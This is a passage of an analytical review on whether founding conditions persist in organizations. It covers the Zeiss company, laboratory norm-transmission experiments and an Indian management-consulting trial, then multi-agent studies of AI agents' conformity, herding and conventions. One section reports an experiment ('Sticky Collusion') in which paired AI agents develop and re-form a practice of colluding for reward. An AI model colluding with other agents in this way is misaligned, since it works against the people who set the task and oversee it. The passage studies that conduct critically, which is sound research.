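Founders also differ in how much change they encourage. Becker describes a study by Zuzul and Tripsas in which some startup founders saw themselves as revolutionaries and rejected useful changes that they thought would make the company less novel. Others saw themselves as discoverers and responded to new conditions by experimenting. Discoverers might pass on a readiness to change, as Bryant suggested. If so, a company could keep its founder's outlook while replacing every product and department the founder created, and researchers who studied only products and departments would conclude that the imprint had gone.

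When a political system collapses, a whole population of organizations has to adapt at once. Kriauciunas and Kale studied Lithuanian companies that had to adjust to a market economy after decades of socialism. They found that a socialist imprint made it harder for companies to change how they operated, although how a company searched for new knowledge also mattered. The imprint came from the companies' surroundings, not from individual founders. It slowed adaptation but did not prevent it, which is a weaker claim than saying that imprints are permanent.

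Both outcomes occurred at Zeiss after it split into an eastern and a western company. The eastern company set up central development and research departments in March 1946, whereas the western one gave its product departments their old responsibilities for another 20 years. The managers had the same training, yet they made different choices within a year of separating. Both companies kept the offices for calculation and drawing, which optical work most clearly required. The product departments' responsibilities depended more on custom and lasted only in the West.

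### Survivors and striking cases

Becker chose Zeiss partly because earlier histories suggested that its features had persisted to an extreme degree. This was sensible because he wanted to find out how an imprint might last, and he could hardly have studied the teaching of a tradition that had vanished. But because he selected Zeiss for its apparent persistence, the case provides almost no evidence about how often imprints last.

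Suppose 1,000 companies each begin with ten distinctive habits, and accident alone preserves one habit in 200 for a century. Fifty of the 10,000 habits will survive. A historian who looked for old habits could find all fifty, trace each one to a founder, and use archives to document in convincing detail how people had passed it on. The other 9,950 would leave very little to study, especially where the company had closed.

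The archives are another source of bias, because employees wrote the Zeiss documents and decided which ones to keep, as Becker acknowledges, and a company that honours its founders is likely to keep papers that flatter them. Much of the testimony about Carl Zeiss's strictness comes from Abbe and Abbe's former assistant, Moritz von Rohr, neither of whom was a neutral witness. To reduce the bias, Becker compared private letters with public speeches, and employees' accounts with outsiders'. He also asked historians of the company to comment on an earlier version. These historians could correct errors about Zeiss, but they couldn't say whether an equally careful study of a forgotten competitor would have found the same devotion to precision.

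The wider literature does not make up for this with consistent results. Simsek, Fox and Heavey (2015), in *What's Past Is Prologue*, reviewed 119 studies of imprinting and concluded that theory and evidence had become so fragmented that it was no longer clear what an imprint is, where it comes from or how it works. They also found that few researchers had followed organizations over time. Most studies relate a starting condition to a much later outcome and leave out what happened in between, which is what the rival explanations disagree about.

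The number 119 is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. An opera's form, a bank's acquisitions and a law firm's treatment of women can't be measured on the same scale, so nobody can average such results into a typical lifespan for an imprint. Published studies probably also overstate how often imprints last, because someone who finds no trace of the founding in a 40-year-old company has little reason to present the work as a study of imprinting.

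Researchers would need records of a whole founding generation, along with documents from each company's first year, to estimate how often founders' ideas last. Phillips's law-firm records show that researchers can follow a population of organizations for 50 years. Dated evidence of what each founder believed is much rarer, and letters like the one Zeiss wrote in 1855 have mostly survived where a company succeeded well enough to keep them.

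## Experiments with people: planted traditions and imposed management practices

Archives mostly preserve the habits that lasted. An experimenter can plant a habit in a new group, replace the members one at a time, and count how many replacements the habit survives, even if it survives none. The experimenter also knows where the habit came from, which a historian often has to infer. Psychologists and sociologists have run such experiments with small groups of strangers in laboratories. The closest equivalent in business is an experiment in Indian textile plants, where economists introduced new management practices and returned years later to see how many remained.

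### Estimates in a dark room

A small, stationary light in a completely dark room seems to move. Nobody can measure this movement, so people asked to estimate it rely heavily on what others say. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used the illusion to start traditions in groups of two to four people. One to three of the first members were confederates, who worked for the experimenters but posed as ordinary participants. The confederates claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people who had heard no such claims reported about 4 inches.

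After each round of judgments, or generation, one member left and a newcomer arrived, so a group of four that began with three confederates had none by its fourth generation. Estimates stayed too high for several generations after the last confederate had left, but they fell towards the natural level in every condition, even the strongest ones, which Jacobs and Campbell had thought might produce a tradition that lasted without weakening. Starting with more confederates made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell attributed the decline partly to each newcomer giving slightly lower estimates than the people they learned from.

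In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the tradition had failed because it was hard to believe. People's natural estimates varied over about 7 inches, but the confederates' estimates had stayed within an inch of each other. In the new version, the confederates' estimates also varied over 7 inches, from 9 to 15 in a moderate condition and from 15 to 21 in an extreme one. Each condition had two groups of four teenage boys, and each boy made 30 judgments per generation. All the confederates had left after three generations, and the groups continued for another eight.

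| Generation after the last confederate left | Moderate: median estimate | Moderate: share in planted range | Extreme: median estimate | Extreme: share in planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches | 91% | 16.5 inches | 63% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 83% | 12.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 72% | 7.7 | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 37% | 6.5 | 1% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 27% | 6.0 | 2% |

Groups that never had confederates settled at about 4.5 inches. The moderate tradition lost half of its excess over that level in about six generations, and the extreme one in a little over two. The extreme groups started much higher than the moderate ones but gave lower estimates from the fourth generation on. The earlier calculation of how traits fade cannot produce this reversal if fidelity is the same for every trait, because both excesses would shrink by the same proportion each generation. With only two groups per condition, the reversal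 might be partly chance, but the difference in speed is large. How well newcomers learn a tradition seems to depend on how reasonable it looks to them.

The tradition declined partly because of turnover and partly because people abandoned it while they were still in the group. In the extreme condition, three of the four members of the first generation without confederates stayed for the second. That first generation's four members put an average of 63% of their estimates in the planted range, so the three who stayed must have averaged at least 51%, even if the one who left scored 100%. In the second generation, those three averaged about 30%.

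### Easy rules and difficult rules

In these experiments a person could lower an estimate without causing problems for anyone else. Many practices in organizations work only if people follow them together, and Weick and Gilfillan studied a tradition of this kind in 1971. Without talking, the members of a three-person group each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, some much easier to follow than others. The experimenters gave each group either an easy or a difficult procedure and then replaced one member at a time for 11 generations.

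Groups with a difficult procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although many others were just as easy, so merit alone can't explain why they kept that one. They probably kept it because a member who switched alone would make the group miss its target. Suppose the target is 12 and each of three players normally offers a third of it. If the first player switches to a rule that has them offer 10, the group gets 10 + 4 + 4 = 18 and misses. The first procedure thus became a convention, one of several workable procedures that people follow because others do.

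However, according to MacNeil and Sherif, each newcomer was told which procedure the group used by the experimenters, who thus kept repeating the founding instruction. The survival of the easy procedures is therefore only weak evidence that members taught them to one another. The repeated instruction also makes it more striking that groups dropped the difficult procedures.

### Official titles and advice

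A practice may also last longer if it seems to belong to an organization rather than just to the person demonstrating it. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, tested this with the illusion of the moving light. In one condition, participants heard the first estimates of how far the light moved from another individual. In a second, the experimenter described the group as an organization, and in a third, the person giving the estimates also held an office in it, "Light Operator". The more official the setting, the more uniformly people passed on the estimates, the better they maintained them and the more they resisted changing them.

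Zucker (1987) explains that researchers call a practice institutional when it works like a rule and belongs to a formal structure rather than to particular people. A position imprint could form this way, since colleagues may expect the next holder of an office to behave like the last. But a title can also suggest expertise. Participants may have thought that a Light Operator knew more about the light, which would make copying the operator a sensible way to answer a hard question.

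In experiments published in 2003, the economists Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher gave people a better reason to pass something on. Two players had to coordinate, although each preferred a different outcome. Successors then took their places, and the first players could advise them and earned more if the successors did well. Advice was much better at creating conventions than a record of how earlier players had behaved. A newcomer with only a record still has to work out which parts of it to copy.

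### Five months of consulting in India

None of these participants had a job or a business to lose. By contrast, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) studied 17 family-owned and family-managed firms near Mumbai that wove cotton fabric. The firms had been operating for 20 years on average and had about 270 employees each.

In 2008 the researchers hired an international consultancy, whose consultants spent a month at each of 20 plants assessing management and recommending changes. At 14 of the plants, which belonged to 11 of the firms, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help make the changes. The other six plants received only the assessment and recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of practical help more than that of knowing what to do.

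The consultants recommended 38 practices, most of them basic, covering factory operations, quality, inventory, personnel and orders. At the start, 93% of the plants that later received help recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily, and none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

| Plants | Share of the 38 practices in use, 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
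| Recommendations and help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Recommendations only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

By 2017 the plants that received help had lost 40% of their gain, and the others had lost two-thirds of theirs. At a steady rate of loss, the gain would halve in about 11 years with help and 5 years without it. People at one leading consultancy generally believed that such improvements last about three years, which was too pessimistic. Before the return visit, the researchers and consultants also underestimated how many of the practices the plants with help would be using, predicting 40% on average.

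Bloom and colleagues write in their 2020 article, as in the earlier working paper, that these plants dropped "about half" of the practices they had adopted. The working paper's details suggest that this differs from 40% because it leaves out the practices the plants added. If we count each practice at each plant separately, the plants dropped 16.7% of the total between 2011 and 2017, about half of the original gain of 35 percentage points. They also added 2.6%, so the net loss was about 14 points, or 40% of the gain.

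Bloom and colleagues also conclude that the gap between the two groups stayed at about 20 points. Adjusting for each plant's score in 2008, they estimate a gap of 20.6 points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017. Going by the scores in the table, however, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 14. Some of the 14 plants had closed by 2017, and when the researchers included only plants present in both years, their estimate fell from 24.9 points to 21.8. The gap therefore probably narrowed somewhat, but it was still large by every calculation.

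This is stronger evidence that past events matter than any of the company histories. The firms that received help were chosen at random, the consultants had left years before, and all the firms were in the cloth industry. The remaining gap is an example of hysteresis. It is weaker evidence of founder imprinting, since the change came about 20 years after the average firm began, and the same families still ran the firms.

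### The practices that lasted

The plants did not drop practices at random. For some of the practices, the table shows how many plants adopted them after 2008 and how many of those plants had stopped using them by 2017.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying written procedures for weaving and related work | 7 | 7 |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
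| Daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Daily meetings about efficiency with the production team | 19 | 3 |
| Displaying the responsibilities of managers and supervisors | 9 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |

Plants tended to keep practices that were already common before the experiment. They often dropped practices that needed a manager's attention every day, unless those practices helped keep the machines running. As in the number game, more difficult practices seem to have been dropped sooner. Writing a procedure on the wall did little to preserve it, unlike Abbe's legally binding statutes at Zeiss.

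The yes-or-no scores may exaggerate what the plants lost. Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, describe work groups whose members switch jobs often while learning one another's work, then less often once everyone can do it. An observer who counted only the switches would think the practice was disappearing. Similarly, a weaving plant might take down its written procedures because the workers now know them. The researchers would score that as a dropped practice even if no one worked differently.

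Some of what lasted probably did so because it was useful. Bloom and colleagues estimate that in 2017 the firms that had received help ran about 51% more looms per employee than they would have without it. Their widely repeated figure of 35% higher labour productivity is less direct. They had no output data for 2017, so they calculated it from looms per employee, using the relationship between looms per employee and productivity in an earlier industry survey. If preventive maintenance saves money, a manager can keep it for that reason alone, so its survival does not show an imprint. History matters more in explaining why the other firms still lagged, since the consultants had recommended the same practices to them.

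### When the manager left

Directors and plant managers told the researchers why they had dropped each practice. At the plants that received help, a new plant manager accounted for 9.9 of the 16.7 percentage points. Another 3.9 points came from directors having less time for the plant, and 2.9 points from a judgment that the practice was not worthwhile.

The answer "a new manager" indicates when a practice ended but doesn't fully explain why. The new manager may never have learned the practice, or may have considered it useless. Managers might also leave because a plant is already in trouble, and that trouble may also be why practices are lost. It is also easy for those who remain to blame someone who has left.

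Bloom and colleagues suggest that the practices were vulnerable because they had not yet become established norms. Results from the firms' other plants complicate this explanation. The consultants did not work in those plants, but directors copied practices there from the plants the consultants had helped. The other plants used 47% of the practices in both 2011 and 2017, and by 2017 they scored about the same as the plants that had received direct help. They adopted many of the practices later, so those practices had even less time to become norms. Yet a new manager accounted for only 0.6 percentage points of their losses, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two kinds of plant changed managers.

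One possible reason is that the practices depended on different people. The consultants had worked with each plant's own managers, who took what they had learned with them when they left. At the other plants the practices had come from the directors, who belonged to the owning family and stayed. This is a guess based on a few plants, but it suggests that anyone trying to correct an established organization should teach the people likely to stay.

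Other attempts to change organizations have had mixed results. Goodman and Dean concluded from earlier research that ambitious programmes of the 1970s often did not last, even when they succeeded at first. Bloom and colleagues cite two studies in which the firms were smaller and the consulting lighter than in their own, and the owners gradually dropped the new practices within three years. They also cite Giorcelli's work on Italian firms whose managers went on training trips to the United States in the 1950s. Those firms did better for the next 15 years than firms that had applied for the trips but not received them.

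### Experiments and long histories

The laboratory studies give the clearest evidence about causes, because the experimenter chose the tradition and decided when each person left. But the groups lasted only a short series of sessions, and nothing important depended on the participants' judgments of the light. MacNeil and Sherif point out that their participants wanted only to do well in front of others, and that attitudes on matters people care about, such as religion, may last for generations. The Indian firms had money and jobs at stake, but there were only 17 of them, and the researchers did not control who left.

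We can compare a laboratory tradition with a company's by counting complete replacements of the membership instead of years. A group of four that replaces one person per generation turns over completely in four generations, so MacNeil and Sherif's moderate tradition lost half of its excess in about one and a half replacements. At Zeiss, the product departments kept the same responsibilities for about 70 years. If managers stayed for 20 years on average, that is three and a half replacements. The laboratory tradition would have kept only about 20% of its excess after that many.

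Selection explains part of this disagreement, since Becker chose Zeiss because its features had lasted. Teaching probably explains part of it too. Abbe spent two years training one manager, while a newcomer in the dark room heard a few minutes of other people's guesses. The laboratory results don't rule out that a tradition can last a century, but they make it unlikely that one will do so merely because it came first, particularly if each new member can see that something else fits the situation better.

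In the Indian experiment, lasting differences between firms began after founding, whereas the histories trace them to founding. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, found that companies with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way for the next decade. Most of the variation came from stable differences between firms, which they interpret as imprints from around the time of founding. But a stable difference may have begun at any time before the records start. Someone who first measured the Indian firms in 2011 would have found the better-managed ones still ahead in 2017, and might have credited their founders with what consultants had done a few years earlier.

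## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can test whether a population of AI agents depends on its starting state by changing that state and running the population again with everything else the same. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this with opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave groups of 50 agents two positions to choose between and checked whether a group that began with a majority on one side kept that majority.

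### Fifty agents and two opinions

All the agents in a group ran on the same language model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and the opinions they supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and could not see its own previous answer. Every agent also got a new random name at each step. In effect, each answer came from a newcomer, so an opinion could persist only through the list of what other agents supported.

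They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, but a few were trivial, such as cats and dogs. If we call the two opinions A and B, the state of a group of N agents is its collective opinion,

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

where N_A and N_B are the numbers supporting each side. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports B.

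Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the clearest example. The researchers had groups of 50 agents choose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, with 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. Groups that began evenly split consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 agents began in favour of biological classification, some groups moved to self-identification and others to biological classification. When 45 did, nearly every group ended in favour of biological classification. The model and prompt were the same throughout, so the change in outcomes across these conditions came from the starting split.

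But the starting state did not always matter. Groups of the same model always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when almost all their agents began by favouring fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, ended up on the same side of the gender question from every starting point.

### The conformity equation

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a single agent chose A at each value of m. Almost all their models and opinion pairs fitted one curve:

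P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses A. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, so P(m) rises from near 0 to near 1 as A becomes more popular. β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at higher values it follows the majority more closely. h measures the model's own bias and is positive if that bias is towards A. A model with h = 0.1 is equally likely to choose A or B when m = −0.1, which is when 45% of the group supports A and 55% supports B.

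A group stops drifting when the share of agents that would choose A equals the share that already supports it. That share is (1 + m)/2, so the steady states satisfy

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is 1 or less, this equation has only one solution, and every group ends up in the same state. If β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak, it has three solutions. Two are stable states, one favoring A and the other B. The third lies between them and separates the starting points that lead to each.

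Suppose the model leans towards A. As h increases, the stable state on the B side and the dividing point move closer together until they merge and disappear. At that moment the curve tanh[β(m + h)] touches the straight line m without crossing it, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve at a steady state is β(1 − m²). Setting this equal to 1 and taking the solution on the B side gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting that value back into the steady-state equation gives the boundary:

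h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If the leaning is weaker than h_c in either direction, a group can remain on the side its model disfavours. If it is stronger, the group returns to the favoured side from any starting point.

For β = 2, the square root is about 0.707 and its artanh is about 0.881, so h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The table gives the equation's predictions for leanings on either side of that boundary.

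| Leaning h | Chance that an agent chooses A in an evenly split group | Final support for A if all start with A | Final support for A if all start with B | Starting support that A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% | 3% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 99% | 6% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 99% | 99% | None |

With a leaning of 0.2 toward A, each agent would choose A more than two-thirds of the time if the others were evenly split. Yet a group that started with B would still have about 94% support for B.

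These predictions assume a very large group. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually choose A by chance to carry the group past the dividing point. The same equation gives a rough estimate of how long this takes. A group of 50 with β = 2 would stay with B for tens of thousands of rounds if h were 0.1, but for only about a hundred if h were 0.2, where a round is one answer per agent on average. De Marzo and colleagues write that such states can last indefinitely, but they also call them metastable, meaning long-lived but not permanent. The second description is more accurate, especially for small groups and leanings near the boundary.

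### How often the starting state lasted

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where the starting state can last, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model in the study and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the region's boundary, the researchers ran ten groups for each of 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with about 95% of its agents on the disfavoured side. Groups whose pair was inside the region tended to stay on that side, while groups whose pair was outside it moved to the favoured side. This is good evidence for the equation, because measurements of single answers predicted what whole groups did later.

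The wording of the prompt can also decide whether the starting state matters. The researchers tried five versions with three models, and the S-shaped curve appeared in all of them. But β and h changed enough that a pair could fall inside the region with one wording and outside it with another. As group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed about the same or rose, while the leaning tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore depend slightly more on where they start.

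De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach after an even start. The opinion need not be harmful. For example, a group of agents that would choose cats after an even start counts as misaligned if it settles on dogs.

The published prompt also has a weakness. It lists the other agents' opinions but never separately names the two options, so once all the others support B, an agent has to choose without seeing A mentioned. A unanimous group might then stay unanimous simply because its members haven't been told about the alternative, which could make its consensus look more stable than it would otherwise be. This cannot explain why groups with 45 agents on one side moved further in that direction, since every agent's list at the start included at least four supporters of the other opinion.

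### Temporary stubborn agents

De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether temporary members can have a lasting effect on a group. They added "stubborn" agents, which always supported the same opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 ordinary ones to biological classification, and the group stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. On the energy question, the group returned to renewable energy even after 225 stubborn agents had been added and removed, as the equation predicts for a pair outside the region.

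In a further test, the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 supporting B, through zero, to 30 supporting A, and then back. The group showed hysteresis, meaning that with the same number of stubborn agents it could favor either A or B, depending on the direction of the change.

Delay may explain part of the difference, however. The researchers allowed only 50 updates at each level before measuring. If each update was one agent's answer, as in the main experiment, about 36% of the agents would not have answered by then. The groups that kept their new opinion after the stubborn agents left are therefore better evidence of a lasting effect.

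The equation also predicts that a group is easier to tip towards its model's leaning than away from it. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 stubborn supporters of B would tip a group of 50 away from A, but 6 stubborn supporters of A would tip it back.

The founding has no special importance in this equation. A temporary group of stubborn agents has the same effect in the thousandth round as in the first, if the population's opinion is the same when they arrive. The result is hysteresis without a sensitive period, so it does not meet Marquis and Tilcsik's definition of an imprint. Early events would matter more than later ones only if something made the population's opinion harder to change as the population got older.

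### Early recommendations and runaway cascades

A growing record can have that effect. If an app shows how many people have recommended each song, one recommendation changes the ranking a lot when there are ten in total and hardly at all when there are a thousand. In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with AI agents.

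Their agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which had titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent took part once. It saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one world of 1,440 agents without recommendation counts to measure each song's own appeal. They also ran eight worlds of 720 agents that saw the counts beside titles in random order, and eight more that saw the titles ranked by count.

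They then compared two predictors of a song's popularity in the worlds with counts. One was its appeal in the world without counts, and the other was its share of the first 30 agents' recommendations in the same world with counts. The table gives the correlations for four of the models and for the people in Music Lab. The correlations for appeal use a song's overall share in each world, and those for the first 30 use its share among everyone who came later.

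| Population | Random order: appeal | Random order: first 30 | Ranked by count: appeal | Ranked by count: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for all 13 models when the list was ranked, and for all but GPT-5 when the order was random.

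A high correlation with the first 30 does not by itself show that early accidents mattered, because agents that all liked the same songs would produce one without influencing each other. Shared taste could explain much of the result for Gemini 3 Flash, where the two predictors did about equally well. It cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 27B, whose later agents closely followed the early ones but chose very different songs from the agents that saw no counts. For every model, songs' shares also differed more between worlds with counts than between two random halves of the world without them. Early choices therefore had some effect in every population, but a much larger one in some than in others.

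In 15 of the 16 human worlds that showed download counts, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal in the second half. The AI worlds showed no consistent tendency, and when the list was ranked, their average change was close to zero. But people listened to music while the agents read lyrics, so it is hard to tell how much of this contrast comes from a difference between people and AI. Popularity in the AI worlds might also have moved closer to the songs' appeal after more than 720 agents.

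This experiment resembles a founding more closely than the one with opinions, because the first 30 agents had an unusually large influence and were gone before the other 690 acted. However, the later agents learned from the early ones only through the counts shown on the screen, so hiding or clearing those counts would probably have ended the effect.

The two studies seem to give conflicting evidence on whether better models are more at risk. De Marzo and colleagues compared models within three families and found that larger ones usually conformed more, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general index of ability followed the crowd less. Reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering, may partly explain the difference. De Marzo and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept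 it to a minimum, whereas the best performers in the song experiment all used it. Among the Gemma models, which did not reason, the 27B version departed further from the songs' own appeal than the smaller 12B version. Reasoning may therefore protect a population, while size alone may not help.

### Conventions and committed minorities

An agent gains nothing by choosing a popular song, but it has a reason to follow a convention that other agents follow. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied conventions in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* using the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each proposes a name, and both succeed if the names match. Each agent remembers its past games and uses them to guess what its next partner will propose.

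The populations agreed on a name without central direction. They also chose some names more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. This tendency, which the researchers call collective bias, limits the influence of founding conditions. If the process itself favours one name, populations with different early histories will often reach the same convention.

Critics suggested that the models might be reproducing experiments described in their training data, and objected that it was trivial for an agent to repeat the name it had remembered. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the memory rule is a standard part of the game and that the criticism does not account for the collective bias. The reply is fairly convincing about the bias. Training on descriptions of such games might teach a model that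 groups tend to agree, but it would not teach the model which of several arbitrary names to favour.

Small minorities of agents that always used a different name were able to overturn established conventions. In controlled experiments with people, a committed minority needed to be about 25% of the group to do so, though studies of real societies have suggested figures from 0.3% to 40%.

Even a small minority may eventually change a population's convention if it never leaves. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents, not language models, that followed the majority of their neighbours. A few committed agents moved around the network and kept to a different convention. In most settings the whole population eventually adopted it, and the main question was how long this took. An old convention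 might therefore last mainly because nobody has opposed it for long enough.

How agents are connected and how much they remember also affect which conventions survive. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, put 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each had three neighbours. In each game, two neighbours each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 games. Before any game, the model chose all ten letters about equally often, so any agreement had to come from what happened during play.

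Across 432 runs, more rival conventions survived when agents had longer memories. More also survived in centralized networks, in which clusters of agents mostly played among themselves, than in decentralized ones. With a memory of 10 games, the number of conventions settled after about 190 of the 1,600 rounds in centralized networks, compared with 615 in decentralized networks. The centralized networks had split into local factions, so neighbours matched 89% of the time at the end even though the population as a whole had not agreed.

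Each agent played about once every eight rounds, so its memory of 10 games covered only about the last 80 rounds. By the end, the agents had long forgotten the games in which the factions formed. Local agreement can outlast any memory of how it began, because each agent keeps giving its neighbours new reasons to continue. This makes it a better example of self-renewing behaviour than the song counts are. However, the agents all began with empty memories, so the differences came from early accidents and not from anything a founder had introduced.

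### Planted norms at a fishing lake

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents fish from a shared lake, which would recover if they left enough fish but collapse if they took too many. Each agent began with a short personal rule, such as the altruistic "Preserve the lake for future generations" or the selfish "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

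In every round the agents chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, rewrote their personal rules and voted on a rule for the community. The original sentence would therefore survive only if the agents kept writing something like it. The researchers ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs per condition. They measured how many rounds each community lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

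The paper describes the agents' behaviour as "stickier to the initial norm" than that of simulated agents that copy successful neighbours. But its results suggest that the choice of model mattered more than the initial norm. When fish grew back quickly, differences between models accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the initial mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for 2%. Communities of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds whichever rule they began with. Communities of DeepSeek-R1 adapted more and often reached the 50-round limit.

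The initial mix of rules had a clearer effect when fish grew back slowly. Under that condition, communities of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while communities of smaller models collapsed early however they started. The initial mix had no significant effect across all models together, but its effect differed significantly between models. A founder's instruction might therefore strongly affect one model's agents and barely affect another's.

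Gupta and colleagues also write that GPT-4o kept its fishing targets essentially unchanged, but in the example rules they print, its target fell from an effort of 1.0 at the start to 0.9 by round 10, 0.8 by round 20 and 0.6 by round 30. DeepSeek-R1's target reached 0.6 by round 10. On this evidence, GPT-4o did leave its first norm, but more slowly than DeepSeek-R1.

### Replacing members

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tests how an established group of agents responds when new members arrive with different expectations, which none of the experiments above does. Twelve agents played a game in which each decided how much of its money to contribute to a common fund. Every agent also reported what it thought others usually gave and what it thought they ought to give. At round 10 or round 20, newcomers replaced four of the agents, with prompts stating that members ought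 to give half as much as the group then expected.

The newcomers disturbed both expectations and contributions at first. Five rounds after the change at round 20, the gap between newcomers and older members had almost disappeared, but after the change at round 10, part of it remained. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that a more established norm recovers better.

This is one of the few signs that age strengthens a norm among AI agents, though age may not be the direct cause. The members' expectations became much more alike as the game went on, so newcomers at round 20 faced a clearer standard. A young group with equally uniform expectations might have absorbed newcomers just as well. The models were also small or older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers followed the groups for only five rounds after each change.

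*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, along with Gemini and DeepSeek models. The researchers let pairs of agents develop a practice of colluding, then replaced one or both agents and kept the reward for colluding. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one colluder stayed, but in only 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs when one colluder stayed and in 4 of 15 when both were new.

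These results could arise without the newcomer inheriting anything, simply because the other member of the pair had never stopped colluding. The GPT-6-Luna agents that remained from the earlier pairs accepted in 75% of their verdicts. Their new partners accepted in 40%, which was not clearly higher than the 31% among agents in completely new pairs. If collusion requires both members to accept and each decides independently, a colluder at 75% and an uninfluenced newcomer at 31% would both accept about 23% of the time, compared with about 10% for two newcomers. The newcomer's own rate clearly rose only with Gemini, from 22% to 49%.

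The researchers also replaced one model with another. When a GPT-6-Luna colluder stayed and a DeepSeek agent joined it, collusion returned more often than in entirely new pairs, but the DeepSeek agent accepted at almost exactly its usual rate. Its tendency was already so strong that it left little room for influence. The reward was also still in place, so even if newcomers had learned a practice from earlier agents, that practice would have been partly due to the current reward.

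### Inherited prompts and handover notes

Agents can also pass on their prompts directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new agent inherited a slightly altered version of an existing agent's prompt, so every agent could be traced back to a founder. In the condition where populations moved towards using little text, the final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs, compared with none of the 10 runs in a neutral condition.

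A population can descend from one founder without keeping the founder's characteristics. Populations in that condition moved away from their starting point towards shorter and less accurate answers, while those in a different condition became wordier and more accurate. The market's selection seems to have determined how the agents behaved, even though all their prompts descended from one founder's. Comparing populations descended from different founders, under the same selection, would show whether the founder still mattered.

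Agents can lose the founders' knowledge when they pass it on in written notes, even if they are trying to preserve it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), each agent in a chain left a short account of its experience for its successor. All six models tested lost information at the handovers, and a chain of eight agents did only as well as one agent had done after about four turns. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. The limit on note length caused part of the loss, but changing the agent did not cause it. An agent that could read the full record recovered most of the lost information in its note.

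This resembles how traditions faded in MacNeil and Sherif's dark-room experiment, where each newcomer learned from people who had learned from others. It also suggests that a founding instruction will last longer in a file that every agent can read than in a series of summaries.

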